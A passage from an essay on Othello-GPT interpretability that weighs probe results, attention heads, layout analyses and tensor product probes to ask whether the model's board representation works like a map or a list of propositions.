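| black/white/empty | 76.2% | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| mine/theirs/empty | 80.3% | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for "black" and "white" scored below the floor, while the one for "mine" and "theirs" covered 92% of the distance from floor to ceiling. When Garg gave a linear classifier both the summary and the activations, the activations added 18 percentage points to its accuracy for "mine" and "theirs" and nothing for "black" and "white".

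Garg attributes the colour probe's score to the placement of discs without flips. The coin calculation suggests that the probe needs even less information, because it can score about 73% using only which squares are occupied, not who moved there. The high score for mine and theirs is much harder to explain this way. It requires the effects of flips, which a linear probe cannot simulate, so the model must have computed them. Garg's floor would rise if the summary included rough rules for guessing flips. His probes also had only about 4,700 training positions per square, which may be why his nonlinear colour probe did worse than that of Li and colleagues. Neither point comes close to closing the 18-point gap.

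### Attention heads that follow one player

The model's attention heads provide evidence, independent of the choice of probe labels, that "mine" and "theirs" are more than researchers' categories that happen to suit the probes. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move. After move *n*, some attend to the moves of the player who has just moved (*n*, *n* − 2, *n* − 4 and so on), and others to the moves of the player about to move (*n* − 1, *n* − 3 and so on). A head that followed Black would always attend to the odd-numbered moves. These heads switch between Black's moves and White's with each turn, so they follow "my moves" or "their moves".

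Hazineh and colleagues found that such heads made up about five eighths of the attention heads in layer 1 of their own model and nearly all in layers 3 and 4, but only about a fifth in layer 7, by which point the board is largely complete. Such heads also appeared in a model with a single layer, from which a linear probe could read the board about as well as from the first layer of a deep model. Yet changing the encoded board in the one-layer model did not change its moves as predicted, so a probe can succeed on information that the model does not use.

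The heads alone provide only the placement of discs, and later computation has to add the flips. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to detect which squares the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed flips and false alarms, was 97 out of 100. They found this surprising because a transformer does not compute each board by updating the previous one.

Forfeited turns, which the record does not mark, break this alternation. Garg found that the model's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a pass. The model evidently handles most passes correctly, so it cannot be using the move number alone to determine whose turn it is.

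### Whether the board code is unique

A model could encode the state of D4 several times, and a probe would need to find only one copy. Nanda thought some redundancy was likely because Li and colleagues had trained the model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network performs better if it has backups.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model holds more than one copy of its board representation. They trained a probe for each square on the stream after layer 5, with an accuracy of 99.4%. Each probe has three directions, one per output, but only the differences between them affect its answer, so two directions capture everything it uses. They then set the activations' components along those two directions to zero and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored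 33%, no better than a random choice among the three states, and they concluded that the representation is unique.

The 33% figure is a little odd, since always answering "empty" should score about 47% on ordinary positions, but the test may have given the three states equal weight. The experiment rules out only a second copy that a linear probe could read at the same layer. A nonlinear copy could have survived, as could a copy in the stream at an earlier move.

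If a code had two entries for D4, one could change without the other, and Camp takes such partial updates as a sign of sentences. A single entry rules them out. But a list can also have only one entry for each square, so uniqueness removes a possible sign of a list without providing a sign of a map.

### Whether player-relative coding favours a map

Lee and colleagues call the model's perspective on the board "egocentric", a word psychologists use for spatial representations centred on the observer. This suggests that player-relative coding might itself be evidence of a map drawn from the standpoint of the player about to move.

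The best argument for this is that the whole code changes at once, much as a navigation screen that keeps the direction of travel at the top redraws everything when the car turns. After each Othello move, every disc that was not captured switches between "mine" and "theirs". A list of disc colours would need only a few changes per move. Beckmann and Queloz add that the format matches the logic of the game as a human player sees it.

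However, the analogy fails in the most important respect. Places move on the navigation screen, so what was on the left is now at the top, but in Othello-GPT a square such as D4 stays where it is whoever is to move, and only the marker on it is relative to the player. The model also doesn't redraw anything. As Nanda points out, a transformer computes the boards for all moves in parallel, so each point in the game has its own board in its own stream vector. Othello-GPT therefore lacks the feature of maps that impressed Camp, a single representation that changes all at once.

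Someone who favours a list can read the code as a set of indexical propositions. An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it and when. "This square is held by whoever moves now" is an indexical proposition, and it closely fits the probe results. The direction for "D4 is mine" stays the same throughout the game, but it stands for a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc when White is. Similarly, "I am hungry" keeps its meaning while different speakers use it to state different facts. In the derivation, *t* is the part of the context that fixes the reference.

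This is a good description of the code, but maps can contain indexicals too, just as sentences can. A shopping centre map has a dot for "you are here". Military maps commonly show the user's own forces in blue and the enemy's in red, so two opposing armies could print maps of the same valley that differ only in having the colours swapped. A list of villages could also mark each one "ours" or "theirs".

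The military example supports a third view, that player-relative coding concerns what the model represents and not the format. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between colour and ownership, and a map or a list can use either kind of label. Ownership is more useful in both formats because the rules treat the two players alike. If every disc changes colour, White's legal moves become Black's. A model that encodes ownership can therefore use one set of neurons to find legal moves for both players, while one that encodes colour would have to handle each player separately or combine colour with the turn later.

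The finding seems to be about content. If linear probes for black and white had succeeded, neither the map nor the list would have become less plausible, so their failure cannot favour one over the other.

### What "empty" stands for

The probing results bear on two of the five tests, absence and logic. For absence, Nanda and colleagues traced how the model determines that a square is empty. When an attention head attends to a move, it multiplies the move's vector by two matrices and adds the result to the stream at the current position. They calculated the vector that the first-layer heads would add for each of the 60 possible moves and compared it with the probe's direction for "empty" on the same square. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average was −0.862, so the "empty" direction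 is nearly opposite to the vector the heads add when the square has been played.

Researchers confirmed this on 4,569 partial games taken from actual play, each including a move to A4, by replacing that move with another legal one. Which heads changed the probability of "A4 is empty" depended on who had played there, because some heads track only one player's moves.

The mechanism resembles a board diagram. The heads write nothing about A4 until someone plays there. They then add a marker that points away from "empty", which remains for the rest of the game because discs never leave the board. A square without a marker represents an empty square, as Rescorla's rule for maps requires.

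But a square's absence from the game record also means that it is empty, as with the hotel register. The game record is a list, and the model may simply carry this feature over from it. The four centre squares need separate treatment because they are occupied even though no move ever mentions them.

A direct test would erase the marker for a disc and then check whether the model treats the square as empty. Singh and colleagues did the erasure by setting each square's two directions to zero, but they then measured how well a new probe could read the square. In their editing experiments, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations towards "empty", which adds a marker for emptiness instead of removing the marker for a disc.

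### Occupied, but by whom?

The logic test is whether the code can hold incomplete information, such as "D4 is not empty". The early layers seem to hold information of this kind. Before any attention, when the stream holds only the latest move and its position in the game, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy. After the first layer's attention heads, accuracy rises to 98.9%. Ownership can't be read this accurately until later layers. Hazineh and colleagues' three-way probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly after the first layer. Those presumably included nearly all of the empty squares, so the probe must have misidentified the owner of roughly one disc in six. Its accuracy did not pass 99% until the fifth layer.

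So for several layers the stream encodes that some squares are occupied without settling which player owns them. A graded marker can express this as well as a proposition such as "D4 is occupied" can, so the finding doesn't favour propositions.

Nanda describes the state of each square with two directions, one that contrasts empty with occupied and one that contrasts mine with theirs. An activation can be far toward occupied on the first and near the middle of the second, which represents a disc on the square without specifying whose it is.

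Uncertainty that links two squares would be more revealing, because a code with one graded marker per square cannot express it. Suppose an early layer has registered a move that might have captured both D4 and E4, but only if there is a suitable disc at the end of the line. Either way, the two squares have the same owner. A linear probe could be trained to detect this. Whether two discs match is again a product, *m* for D4 times *m* for E4, so by the argument about colour the probe could not compute it from the two ownership directions. If the probe succeeded in a layer where the owners were still unsettled, the model would be encoding the relation between the squares separately from the owner of each.

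### What decoding cannot show

Researchers choose what a probe can return, such as ownership or flips, before they train it. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the legality of moves. These probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to outflank anything, and making a move that only the opponent could make. This doesn't show that the model stores the position as a list of legal moves, and the 64 separate facts that square-by-square probes return are no better evidence that it stores a list of propositions.

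Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which facts we probe for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects. This looks like a nonlinear code for distance, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so a model that calculates gravitational forces might not need the distance itself. They warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions", as happened with black and white.

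There is also a mathematical reason why accuracy cannot reveal the layout of the code. Take any invertible matrix A and multiply every stream vector **x** by it. This can rotate the activation space, stretch it and mix its directions, so that an orderly arrangement of squares becomes a jumble. But a probe with the weights WA⁻¹ will give exactly the same answers as before:

(WA⁻¹)(A**x**) = W**x**

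A probe can therefore score 99.6% whether the directions for the squares are arranged like the board or scrambled. Beckmann and Queloz likewise note that Othello-GPT could have scattered its directions at random and tracked spatial relations by other means. Finding any layout in the code requires comparing the direction for each square with those for its neighbours, using the rows of W.

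## Whether the directions for the squares are arranged like the board

For a given label, such as "mine", each square has one probe direction, which can be treated as a point in the model's 512-dimensional activation space. The layout test is whether the 64 points are arranged like the board, for example whether D4's point is closer to E4's than to H8's.

### How 64 directions can have a shape

The clearest match would be a perfect grid. Number the columns *i* and the rows *j* from 1 to 8, and suppose that the direction for each square is

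**w**ᵢⱼ = **m** + *i***a** + *j***b**

Moving one square to the right then always adds the vector **a**, and moving one square down always adds **b**. If **a** and **b** are perpendicular and equally long, the 64 points form a flat, square grid inside the larger space. This layout preserves distances and also straight lines, which matter in Othello because players outflank discs along them. For example, a player can outflank discs along C4, D4 and E4, but not along C4, D4 and E5.

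At the other extreme, the directions could be random. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.035. All 64 points would then be about equally far apart, whether or not their squares are adjacent on the board.

Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot points from the 512-dimensional space in two or three dimensions. PCA finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular line with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three of these lines preserves as much of the spread as a plot with that many dimensions can. Two dimensions preserve all of the spread for the perfect grid, but only about 5% for 64 random directions, which appear as a shapeless cloud. In intermediate cases, two squares can be close together in the plot but far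 apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

### What the plots look like

An appendix to the original study by Li and colleagues includes plots of this kind, which show the probes' weights in three dimensions with a line between each pair of neighbouring squares. For the trained models, the lines roughly resembled the grid of the board. But probes on a network with random parameters also gave a "somewhat jumbled version" of the grid, and Li and colleagues described the trained models' grid as only somewhat clearer.

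The linear probes for black, white and empty were unsuccessful, so any layout in their directions mostly reflects which squares are occupied and which are empty. The plot for the nonlinear probes shows the second layer's weights. These apply to the probe's own neurons, not directly to the model's residual stream, so the shape may come partly from the probe.

Beckmann and Queloz avoided both problems by repeating the analysis with the linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". They plotted all the directions after layer 7 together in two dimensions. The grid was much clearer. Directions for adjacent squares were next to each other, and each row and column formed a roughly straight line.

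Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for spatial structure without training probes. They object that the PCA plots suggest a meaningful layout but do not measure how meaningful it is. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello games and compared the models' embeddings, the vectors that represent individual moves. For a given game, they took a model's top predicted move and found the three other moves with the most similar embeddings. In the two best models, the most similar move was on an adjacent square.

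A move picked at random would be adjacent only about 10% of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck if the examples are typical. However, Yuan and Søgaard illustrate it with example positions and do not count how often it holds across all 60 moves. In addition, the embeddings represent moves, not the states of squares. They are weights that stay the same in every game, and a model that stores the board as a list could keep its table of neighbours in weights like these.

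Yuan and Søgaard also compared whole positions across models. They learned a linear mapping from one model's final-layer vectors to another's, after which the average cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the pair of models, the training data and the method. The models evidently arrange positions in similar ways despite their different designs. But these models had trained on only 20,000 games, and the top prediction of those trained on synthetic games was still illegal 24% to 38% of the time. Similar geometry can therefore appear in models that have not yet learned the rules well, which suggests that it comes at least partly from simple statistics of the games.

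### The argument from isomorphism

Beckmann and Queloz use the plots to answer a sceptic who doubts that Othello-GPT represents the board at all. The sceptic compares it to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. Someone with the right background knowledge could find the jet streams in the simulation, but we would not say that the climate model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply partly with what they call the "argument from isomorphism", an isomorphism being a one-to-one match that preserves relations. It has four steps:

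1. A conventional program would typically store the squares at arbitrary places in memory. One square might be at address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000. The program would find neighbours with explicit rules, such as adding 1 to the column number, and the board's spatial structure would exist only in those rules.
2. Othello-GPT could have done the same, with randomly scattered directions and separate machinery for spatial relations.
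3. The plots show that neighbouring squares have neighbouring directions.
4. The model's internal structure therefore mirrors the spatial structure of the board, which is not what we would expect from the uninterpretable "spaghetti code" that the sceptic has in mind.

The contrast in the first step is too sharp. Programmers often store a board as an array with the squares in order, but a program can ignore that order and look up each square's neighbours in a table.

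Unlike memory addresses, directions can also interfere with each other. Changing what is stored at one address has no effect on the next, but as Beckmann and Queloz explain, activating one direction slightly activates any other that is not perpendicular to it. This makes the layout more puzzling, because all 192 directions would fit into 512 dimensions without overlap. If the model still gives neighbouring squares overlapping directions, the overlap is either useful or does little harm, perhaps because neighbouring squares are often in the same state anyway.

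Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the model relies on the layout. They acknowledge that the probing method itself may produce some of the spatial signal, as the jumbled grid from the random network suggests. They also note that the model could encode spatial structure in several other ways, such as in the embeddings that Yuan and Søgaard studied. They are reasonably certain only that an isomorphism is present "in some form", and they leave open how the model uses it.

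They also describe the encoded board as a "register of facts" that the model updates during a game. This sounds like a list of propositions, while the argument from isomorphism sounds like a case for a map. The two descriptions are compatible if "register" refers to what the model encodes and "isomorphism" to how it arranges the entries. A theatre's booking ledger, for example, can list seats in the order they stand in the hall. But then the isomorphism shows only that the register is in order, which can also be true of a list.

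Beckmann and Queloz argue that the model treats the squares "as a system of facts". Their evidence is that many squares affect the top prediction of the model trained on championship games, including squares that are far from the move and irrelevant to its legality. In the model trained on random games, mainly the squares that make the move legal affect the prediction. This shows that the models combine facts, but a program that reads facts from a list also combines them. A system of facts in this sense can therefore be encoded as a map or as a list of propositions.

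### When a matching layout counts as representing

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) explains why philosophers require a system to exploit a structural correspondence, not just have one. If we can match internal states to external things freely enough, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else. Exploiting the correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

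*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates a similar condition with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting that information.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed the exploitation condition in detail. Williams borrows Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. We might be able to match the neurons to objects in a person's surroundings so that differences in colour correspond to some relation among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the colours do not represent that relation.

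An orderly code can fail the condition even when the system uses every item in it. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) discusses Shea's example of honeybees, which dance to show other bees where to find nectar. Similar dances stand for similar locations, so the dances as a whole correspond to the landscape. But a bee that follows a dance flies to the location it indicates, without needing to compare two dances to work out how far apart their locations are. The bees therefore don't exploit the relations among the dances, even though they use each dance.

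Othello-GPT could use its directions in the same way. Edits to single squares show only that the model responds to how far its activations lie along a direction. They don't show whether it responds to the angle between two directions. Williams makes the same point about an experiment on factual knowledge in language models, which traced the effects of particular activations but did not test the relations between them.

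There is a reason to doubt that the model needs the angles. Write the part of the stream that encodes the board as a sum, in which each *x* is the strength of one fact and each **d** is its direction:

**x** = *x*₁**d**₁ + *x*₂**d**₂ + … + *x*ₙ**d**ₙ

A neuron with weights **v** responds to *x*₁(**v**·**d**₁) + *x*₂(**v**·**d**₂) and so on. If none of the directions is a weighted sum of the others, **v** can be chosen to give each fact any desired influence on the neuron. The neuron can therefore detect a line of squares wherever their directions lie.

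The layout would matter if the model got from each square to the next by adding the same vector. In the perfect grid, adding **a** to the direction for D4 gives the direction for E4, and adding **a** again gives F4, whereas in a scattered code each step would need a different vector. Williams describes evidence that language models sometimes use a shared vector in this way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that certain layers add a particular vector when a model goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added that vector while the model was processing other countries, the model often produced their capitals, although the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. If Othello-GPT itself added a vector for "one square to the right" when checking a line, that would be good evidence that it uses the layout.

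Williams separates exploitation into two questions. The first is whether the internal relations causally affect the system's processing, which relations among the hues of neurons do not. The second is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal relations match the external structure. He imagines that distances in the activity of a frog's neurons happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the neural distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

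For Othello-GPT, the question about success is the easier of the two. Whether a move is legal depends on which squares are in line, so if the model relied on the layout, we would expect a layout closer to the real board to make it more accurate. The plots provide no evidence that the model is causally sensitive to the layout.

That evidence is hard to obtain, because moving a direction would not show which format the model uses. The later layers' weights fit the current directions. If researchers moved only the direction for D4, those layers would misread D4 even if the model stored the board as a list, just as the program with labelled facts failed when only the labels in the facts changed. If researchers also adjusted the later weights to match, the two changes would cancel out, and the model would behave as before whatever its format.

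Williams instead suggests adjusting the geometry to match the real-world structure more closely in one condition and a rival statistical structure in the other, then seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. He cites a partial precedent by Chen and colleagues (2023), who moved language models' activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country. But Chen and colleagues did not test a rival structure, so we cannot tell whether the models relied on geography or on which place names tend to occur together in text.

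### Neighbouring squares have correlated states

For Othello, the main alternative explanation for the grid is that neighbouring squares tend to be in similar states, which makes their probe directions similar whether or not the model uses the layout. Li and colleagues themselves suggested that the grid may reflect these correlations.

The rules of Othello guarantee such correlations. A new disc must be next to an opponent's disc, so the occupied squares always form one connected group that grows outwards from the centre. The player then flips at least one disc next to the new one, so the two have the same owner right after the move. Longer captures give a whole line of discs the same owner.

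A probe can turn these correlations into a layout even if the model's own directions have none. Suppose the model encodes the owners of D4 and E4 along two perpendicular directions, **d** and **e**, each of length 1. Let +1 stand for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", with both equally common, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two squares. If a probe for D4 starts with all its weights at zero, the first step of training moves it towards the average of the stream vectors, counted positively when D4 is "mine" and negatively when it is "theirs". Ignoring other squares, the two probes therefore start out in these directions:

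D4: **d** + *ρ***e**

E4: **e** + *ρ***d**

The cosine similarity between the two probe directions is 2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*²). A correlation of 0.3 gives a similarity of 0.55, although the model's own directions have a similarity of zero. Further training on clean activations would gradually remove this overlap, but some remains if the activations are noisy or the training is short.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this point more generally. It proves that the direction a model uses to represent a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it, and that two different features can have nearly identical probe directions. A plot of probe directions therefore may not show how the model's own directions are arranged. These mismatches disappear if both kinds of vectors have lengths close to 1.

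The random network is the best evidence for the rival explanation. Its parameters contain no information about which squares are neighbours, so the traces of a grid must come from the games and board positions that Li and colleagues used to train the probes. The grid is clearer in trained models, and only this difference remains to be explained. Even that might arise because a trained model gives the probes cleaner information about the board.

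The neat rows and columns in the plot by Beckmann and Queloz could come from correlations, which can produce elaborate shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the geometry of word vectors from how often words occur together. It traces the curved shapes found in these vectors to a symmetry in those statistics, in which the association between two words depends on how far apart they are on some underlying scale.

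Something similar should hold for a board. If the similarity of two squares' directions depends only on the distance between the squares and falls off gradually, the two main components in a PCA will change smoothly from column A to column H and from row 1 to row 8, so the plot will look like the board. An orderly grid is therefore hardly stronger evidence than the simpler finding that nearby squares have similar directions.

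A layout can also appear when the representation is inaccurate. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data. Features that the network reconstructed poorly still formed clusters by meaning, because they shared directions with related features. This may be why Li and colleagues' linear probes gave a rough grid even though they could not distinguish black from white.

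Researchers can separate the two possible sources of a shape by leaving the directions out. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) did this for text embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features without labels. One example used twelve features related to months. The analysis considered only how strongly each feature was active, yet a geometric structure still appeared, so it must have come from months that tend to be active together. For Othello, the equivalent would be to run a PCA on the true states of the squares, without any model. If this gave the same grid as the probe directions, the plots would provide no evidence of a layout in the model.

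One simple version of the rival explanation, in which only the timing of moves matters, seems to be wrong. Squares at similar distances from the centre tend to fill at similar times. A1 and H8 both fill late, and they have identical statistics in random games because the opening position looks the same after a half-turn. If only timing mattered, opposite corners would have similar directions and the plot would look like a set of rings. Beckmann and Queloz found rows and columns instead, so the explanation has to rely on correlations between nearby squares. Pairs such as A1 and H8 could also be useful in the comparison that Williams proposes, because predictions based on the board differ from those based on the statistics of the games.

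The model could use the layout as a map even if the layout comes from correlations. The standard example of a map in the brain, the place cells of rats, has a similar basis. Williams describes these neurons, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections and tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the animal is not moving and use the connections to find a short path to a goal. If those models are right, the cells count as a map because the brain uses the relations among them to plan, regardless of what produced those relations.

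The rival explanation therefore undermines the plots as evidence for a map, but it does not show that Othello-GPT has no map. To find out how much of the layout the statistics can explain, researchers need to compare the model with artificial codes that use random directions but keep realistic board positions. Lee and colleagues have since made this comparison.

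## Separating squares from their states with tensor product probes

The comparison with random codes comes from a broader study by Lee and colleagues. They in effect carried out the recurrence test by investigating whether the 192 linear directions could be built from a smaller set of parts, one for each square and one for each state. They used the tensor product, a tool that dates from an older dispute about whether neural networks can represent anything with the structure of a sentence.

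### Binding a state to a square

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes any structured object by its roles and the fillers that occupy them. In the string "aba", the roles are the three positions and the fillers are the letters in them. On an Othello board, the squares are the roles and their states are the fillers.

If a network represented each role and each filler by a vector and added them all together, the sum would not show which filler goes with which role. For example, D4 + mine + E4 + theirs is the same whichever of the two discs is mine. Smolensky's solution is to multiply each role vector by its filler vector before adding. This product, called the outer product or tensor product and written ⊗, is a table of every number in the first vector times every number in the second.

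For example, let the vectors for D4 and E4 be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let those for "mine" and "theirs" be (2, 1) and (1, −2). Suppose D4 is mine and E4 is theirs. To bind D4 to "mine", we multiply the vector for "mine" by the first number in D4's vector to get the first row of the product, and by the second number to get the second row. We bind E4 to "theirs" in the same way, then add the two products to get B, the code for the position.

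| | D4 ⊗ mine | E4 ⊗ theirs | B (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 1 | 1, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Second row | 2, 1 | −1, 2 | 1, 3 |

To find out what is on D4, multiply the rows of B by the numbers in D4's vector and add them:

1 × (3, −1) + 1 × (1, 3) = (4, 2)

For D4, the sum is 1 × (3, −1) + 1 × (1, 3) = (4, 2), which is twice the vector for "mine". For E4, it is 1 × (3, −1) − 1 × (1, 3) = (2, −4), which is twice the vector for "theirs". Smolensky calls this step unbinding. The dot product of the result with each candidate state's vector gives that state's score. For D4, "mine" scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 and "theirs" scores 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0. If the discs' owners were swapped, the rows of B would be (3, −1) and (−1, −3), so the two positions have different encodings.

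The readings are exact because the vectors for D4 and E4 are perpendicular. Smolensky proves that if they overlap, reading one square with its own vector mixes in the state of the other. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, reading D4 returns D4's state plus 0.8 times E4's. A different reading vector can remove E4's state, provided that no square's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The overlap does no harm if both squares are in the same state, since the reading is then 1.8 times the right answer.

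### The probe and its accuracy

Nobody knows in advance whether Othello-GPT has vectors for squares and states, so Lee and colleagues trained a probe to look for them. It has a vector **r** for each of the 64 squares, a vector **f** for each of the three states, and a linear map M that turns the stream vector **x** into a table B:

B = M(**x**)

score for a square and a state = **r** · B · **f**

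For each square, the probe predicts the state with the highest score. The square and state vectors are the same in every position, and only B depends on the game.

In a second, three-way version, each square's vector is the product of a vector **u** for its row and a vector **v** for its column. D4 then shares its row vector with E4 and its column vector with D5. B becomes a three-dimensional array, and the score is B multiplied by **u**, **v** and **f**.

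Lee and colleagues report the following results for layer 7. The last two rows are for linear probes that they simplified by plain rank reduction, which replaces the 192 directions with mixtures of fewer vectors.

| Probe | Dimensions | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 192 directions of 512 numbers | 98,304 | 99% |
| Squares and states | 52 for squares, 2 for states | 56,582 | 99% |
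| Rows, columns and states | 8, 8 and 2 | 65,670 | near perfect |
| Linear, reduced | rank 80 | about 56,000 | 85% |
| Linear, reduced further from the original size only slightly | rank 120 | about 85,000 | 99% |

The tensor product probe for squares and states matches the linear probe's accuracy using about 57.5% as many weights, while a linear probe reduced to the same size misreads 15% of squares. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tensor product probe has found structure in the directions beyond their partial redundancy.

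The state vectors need at least two dimensions to reach this accuracy, so the square vectors alone cannot account for it. One dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "theirs". These are the two contrasts Nanda described. Two dimensions is also consistent with the erasure experiment by Singh and colleagues.

### Why the 64-dimensional version is only a rewriting

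The result would be uninformative if the square vectors had 64 dimensions. Each square could have a dimension to itself, with (1, 0, 0, …) for the first square, (0, 1, 0, …) for the second and so on. Multiplying B by such a vector picks out one row of B, which holds two numbers. M could fill that row with whatever the ordinary linear probe for that square would calculate. Two numbers are enough because two directions capture everything a three-way probe uses. The tensor product probe would then be equivalent to the linear probe, and it would work just as well if the directions had no parts in common.

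Lee and colleagues explain this themselves and confirm it by multiplying each square vector by each state vector and using M to convert the product into a direction in the residual stream. With 64 dimensions, these directions matched those of the independently trained linear probe almost perfectly. With 56 dimensions, too few to simply rewrite the linear probe in this form, the match was still close. However, two accurate probes trained on the same activations would be expected to find similar directions anyway.

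The three-way probe with eight dimensions for rows and eight for columns is also a rewriting, since 8 × 8 is 64. Its learned row vectors were almost perpendicular, so row 1 was no closer to row 2 than to row 8. The row and column vectors act as two labels for a square, like the characters in "D4", rather than as map coordinates, because they don't indicate which rows are adjacent.

The study's interest therefore lies in the compression to 52 dimensions, which is fairly mild, since B has 104 numbers instead of 128. The reduction in weights is also smaller than it looks, because a third of the linear probe's weights are redundant. With two directions per square, the linear probe needs only 65,536 weights, and the tensor product probe uses 14% fewer than that.

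The comparison with rank reduction is more informative, but it favours the tensor product probe. That probe uses the same 52 numbers for D4 in every state, which leaves enough weights to read 104 dimensions of the stream, while a rank-reduced probe of the same size can read only 80. The tensor product probe was also trained to tell the states apart, but rank reduction just keeps the largest components of the existing directions, whether or not they help with that task. A rank-80 probe trained from scratch might well score more than 85%.

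### The same probe on a code without common parts

A control experiment in the study gives a stronger reason for caution. Lee and colleagues drew a random vector of 512 numbers for each of the 192 combinations of square and state, then encoded positions from real games by adding the 64 vectors that applied. In this artificial code, the vector for "D4 is mine" is unrelated to the vectors for "D4 is theirs" and "E4 is mine". Yet a tensor product probe read the code with 99% accuracy.

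M makes this possible. In 512 dimensions, 192 random vectors are practically certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can send such vectors anywhere, so it can send the one for "D4 is mine" to exactly D4 ⊗ mine, and each of the other 191 to its own product of square and state. M can therefore produce a table with common parts from a code that has none, so the probe's accuracy on Othello-GPT cannot show that the model's own code has them.

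Researchers could still look for a difference of degree by shrinking the square vectors step by step and recording when accuracy collapses for Othello-GPT and for the random codes. If the model's code survived more compression, its directions would have something in common that random ones lack. Researchers could also repeat the comparison with rank reduction on the random codes, since Lee and colleagues report it only for Othello-GPT.

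Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions can be factorised. They do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products, represents the board in this form, or keeps squares and states in separate parts of its activation space, and they leave the relation between the factors and the model's mechanisms to future work. They edited the encoded board through the factors by exchanging one state vector for another on a chosen square, and the predicted moves changed almost exactly as they should. But edits with ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so this result does not favour the factors over ordinary directions.

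They also suggest that linear directions might be "projections" of a richer underlying structure. For Othello-GPT, the random codes make it equally plausible that the model contains only the directions, and that a probe can derive the factors from them.

### The layout of the square vectors

The square vectors also allow a better layout test than the earlier plots of probe directions. Lee and colleagues plotted the 64 vectors of the 52-dimensional probe with Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along a curved surface. The points formed a saddle shape on which the board's rows and columns were visible.

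To measure the layout, they then found the squares whose vectors were closest to each square's vector, taking as many as the square has neighbours on the board (eight in the interior, five on an edge and three in a corner). About 60% of these were true neighbours, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Most of the others were on the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

For the second measure, they grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns separate them, and averaged the cosine similarity of the vectors within each group. They calculated how much of the variation in similarity these averages explain. They did the same for the probe trained on random codes and for one trained on impossible boards, in which each square's state was random and independent of the others.

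| What the probe learned from | Variance explained by row and column gaps |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random codes for boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with independent random states | 0.03 |

There are 63 possible combinations of gaps, and fitting 63 averages to 2,016 unrelated numbers would explain about 3% of their variance by chance. The figure for the impossible boards therefore shows no layout, so the design of the probe does not create one by itself.

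Real boards raise the figure to 0.24 even though the code is random. The example with a similarity of 0.8 illustrates the likely reason. When 64 vectors have to fit into 52 dimensions, some must overlap, and overlap reduces accuracy least when the squares are usually in the same state. In Othello, those squares tend to be neighbours. This confirms that the statistics of the game can produce a board-like layout even if the model contributes nothing to it, as critics of the earlier plots suspected.

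The model's activations more than double the figure, however, and both control probes also retrieved many more unrelated squares in the first test. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither the probe's architecture nor the board statistics alone can account for the geometry. These comparisons are better evidence of a spatial layout in Othello-GPT than any plot without such controls.

It still has two weaknesses. First, as Lee and colleagues point out, the square vectors are not unique. As with the linear probes, applying an invertible matrix to them can change the angles between them without changing any score, because M can absorb the change. The 0.54 therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training reaches. The controls reduce this problem because their vectors came from the same procedure.

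The random codes are also unrealistically clean, because they contain only the states of the 64 squares, while Othello-GPT's stream also carries information about past moves, recent flips and legal moves. Correlations between squares affect probe directions more when the activations are noisy, so a noisy random code might score higher than 0.24. A stricter control would add realistic noise until a linear probe made as many mistakes on the random code as on the model.

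Even if a layout passed that control, it would not settle whether Othello-GPT uses the layout, because the angles are between the probe's vectors, not Othello-GPT's.

### Subject and predicate, or place and marker

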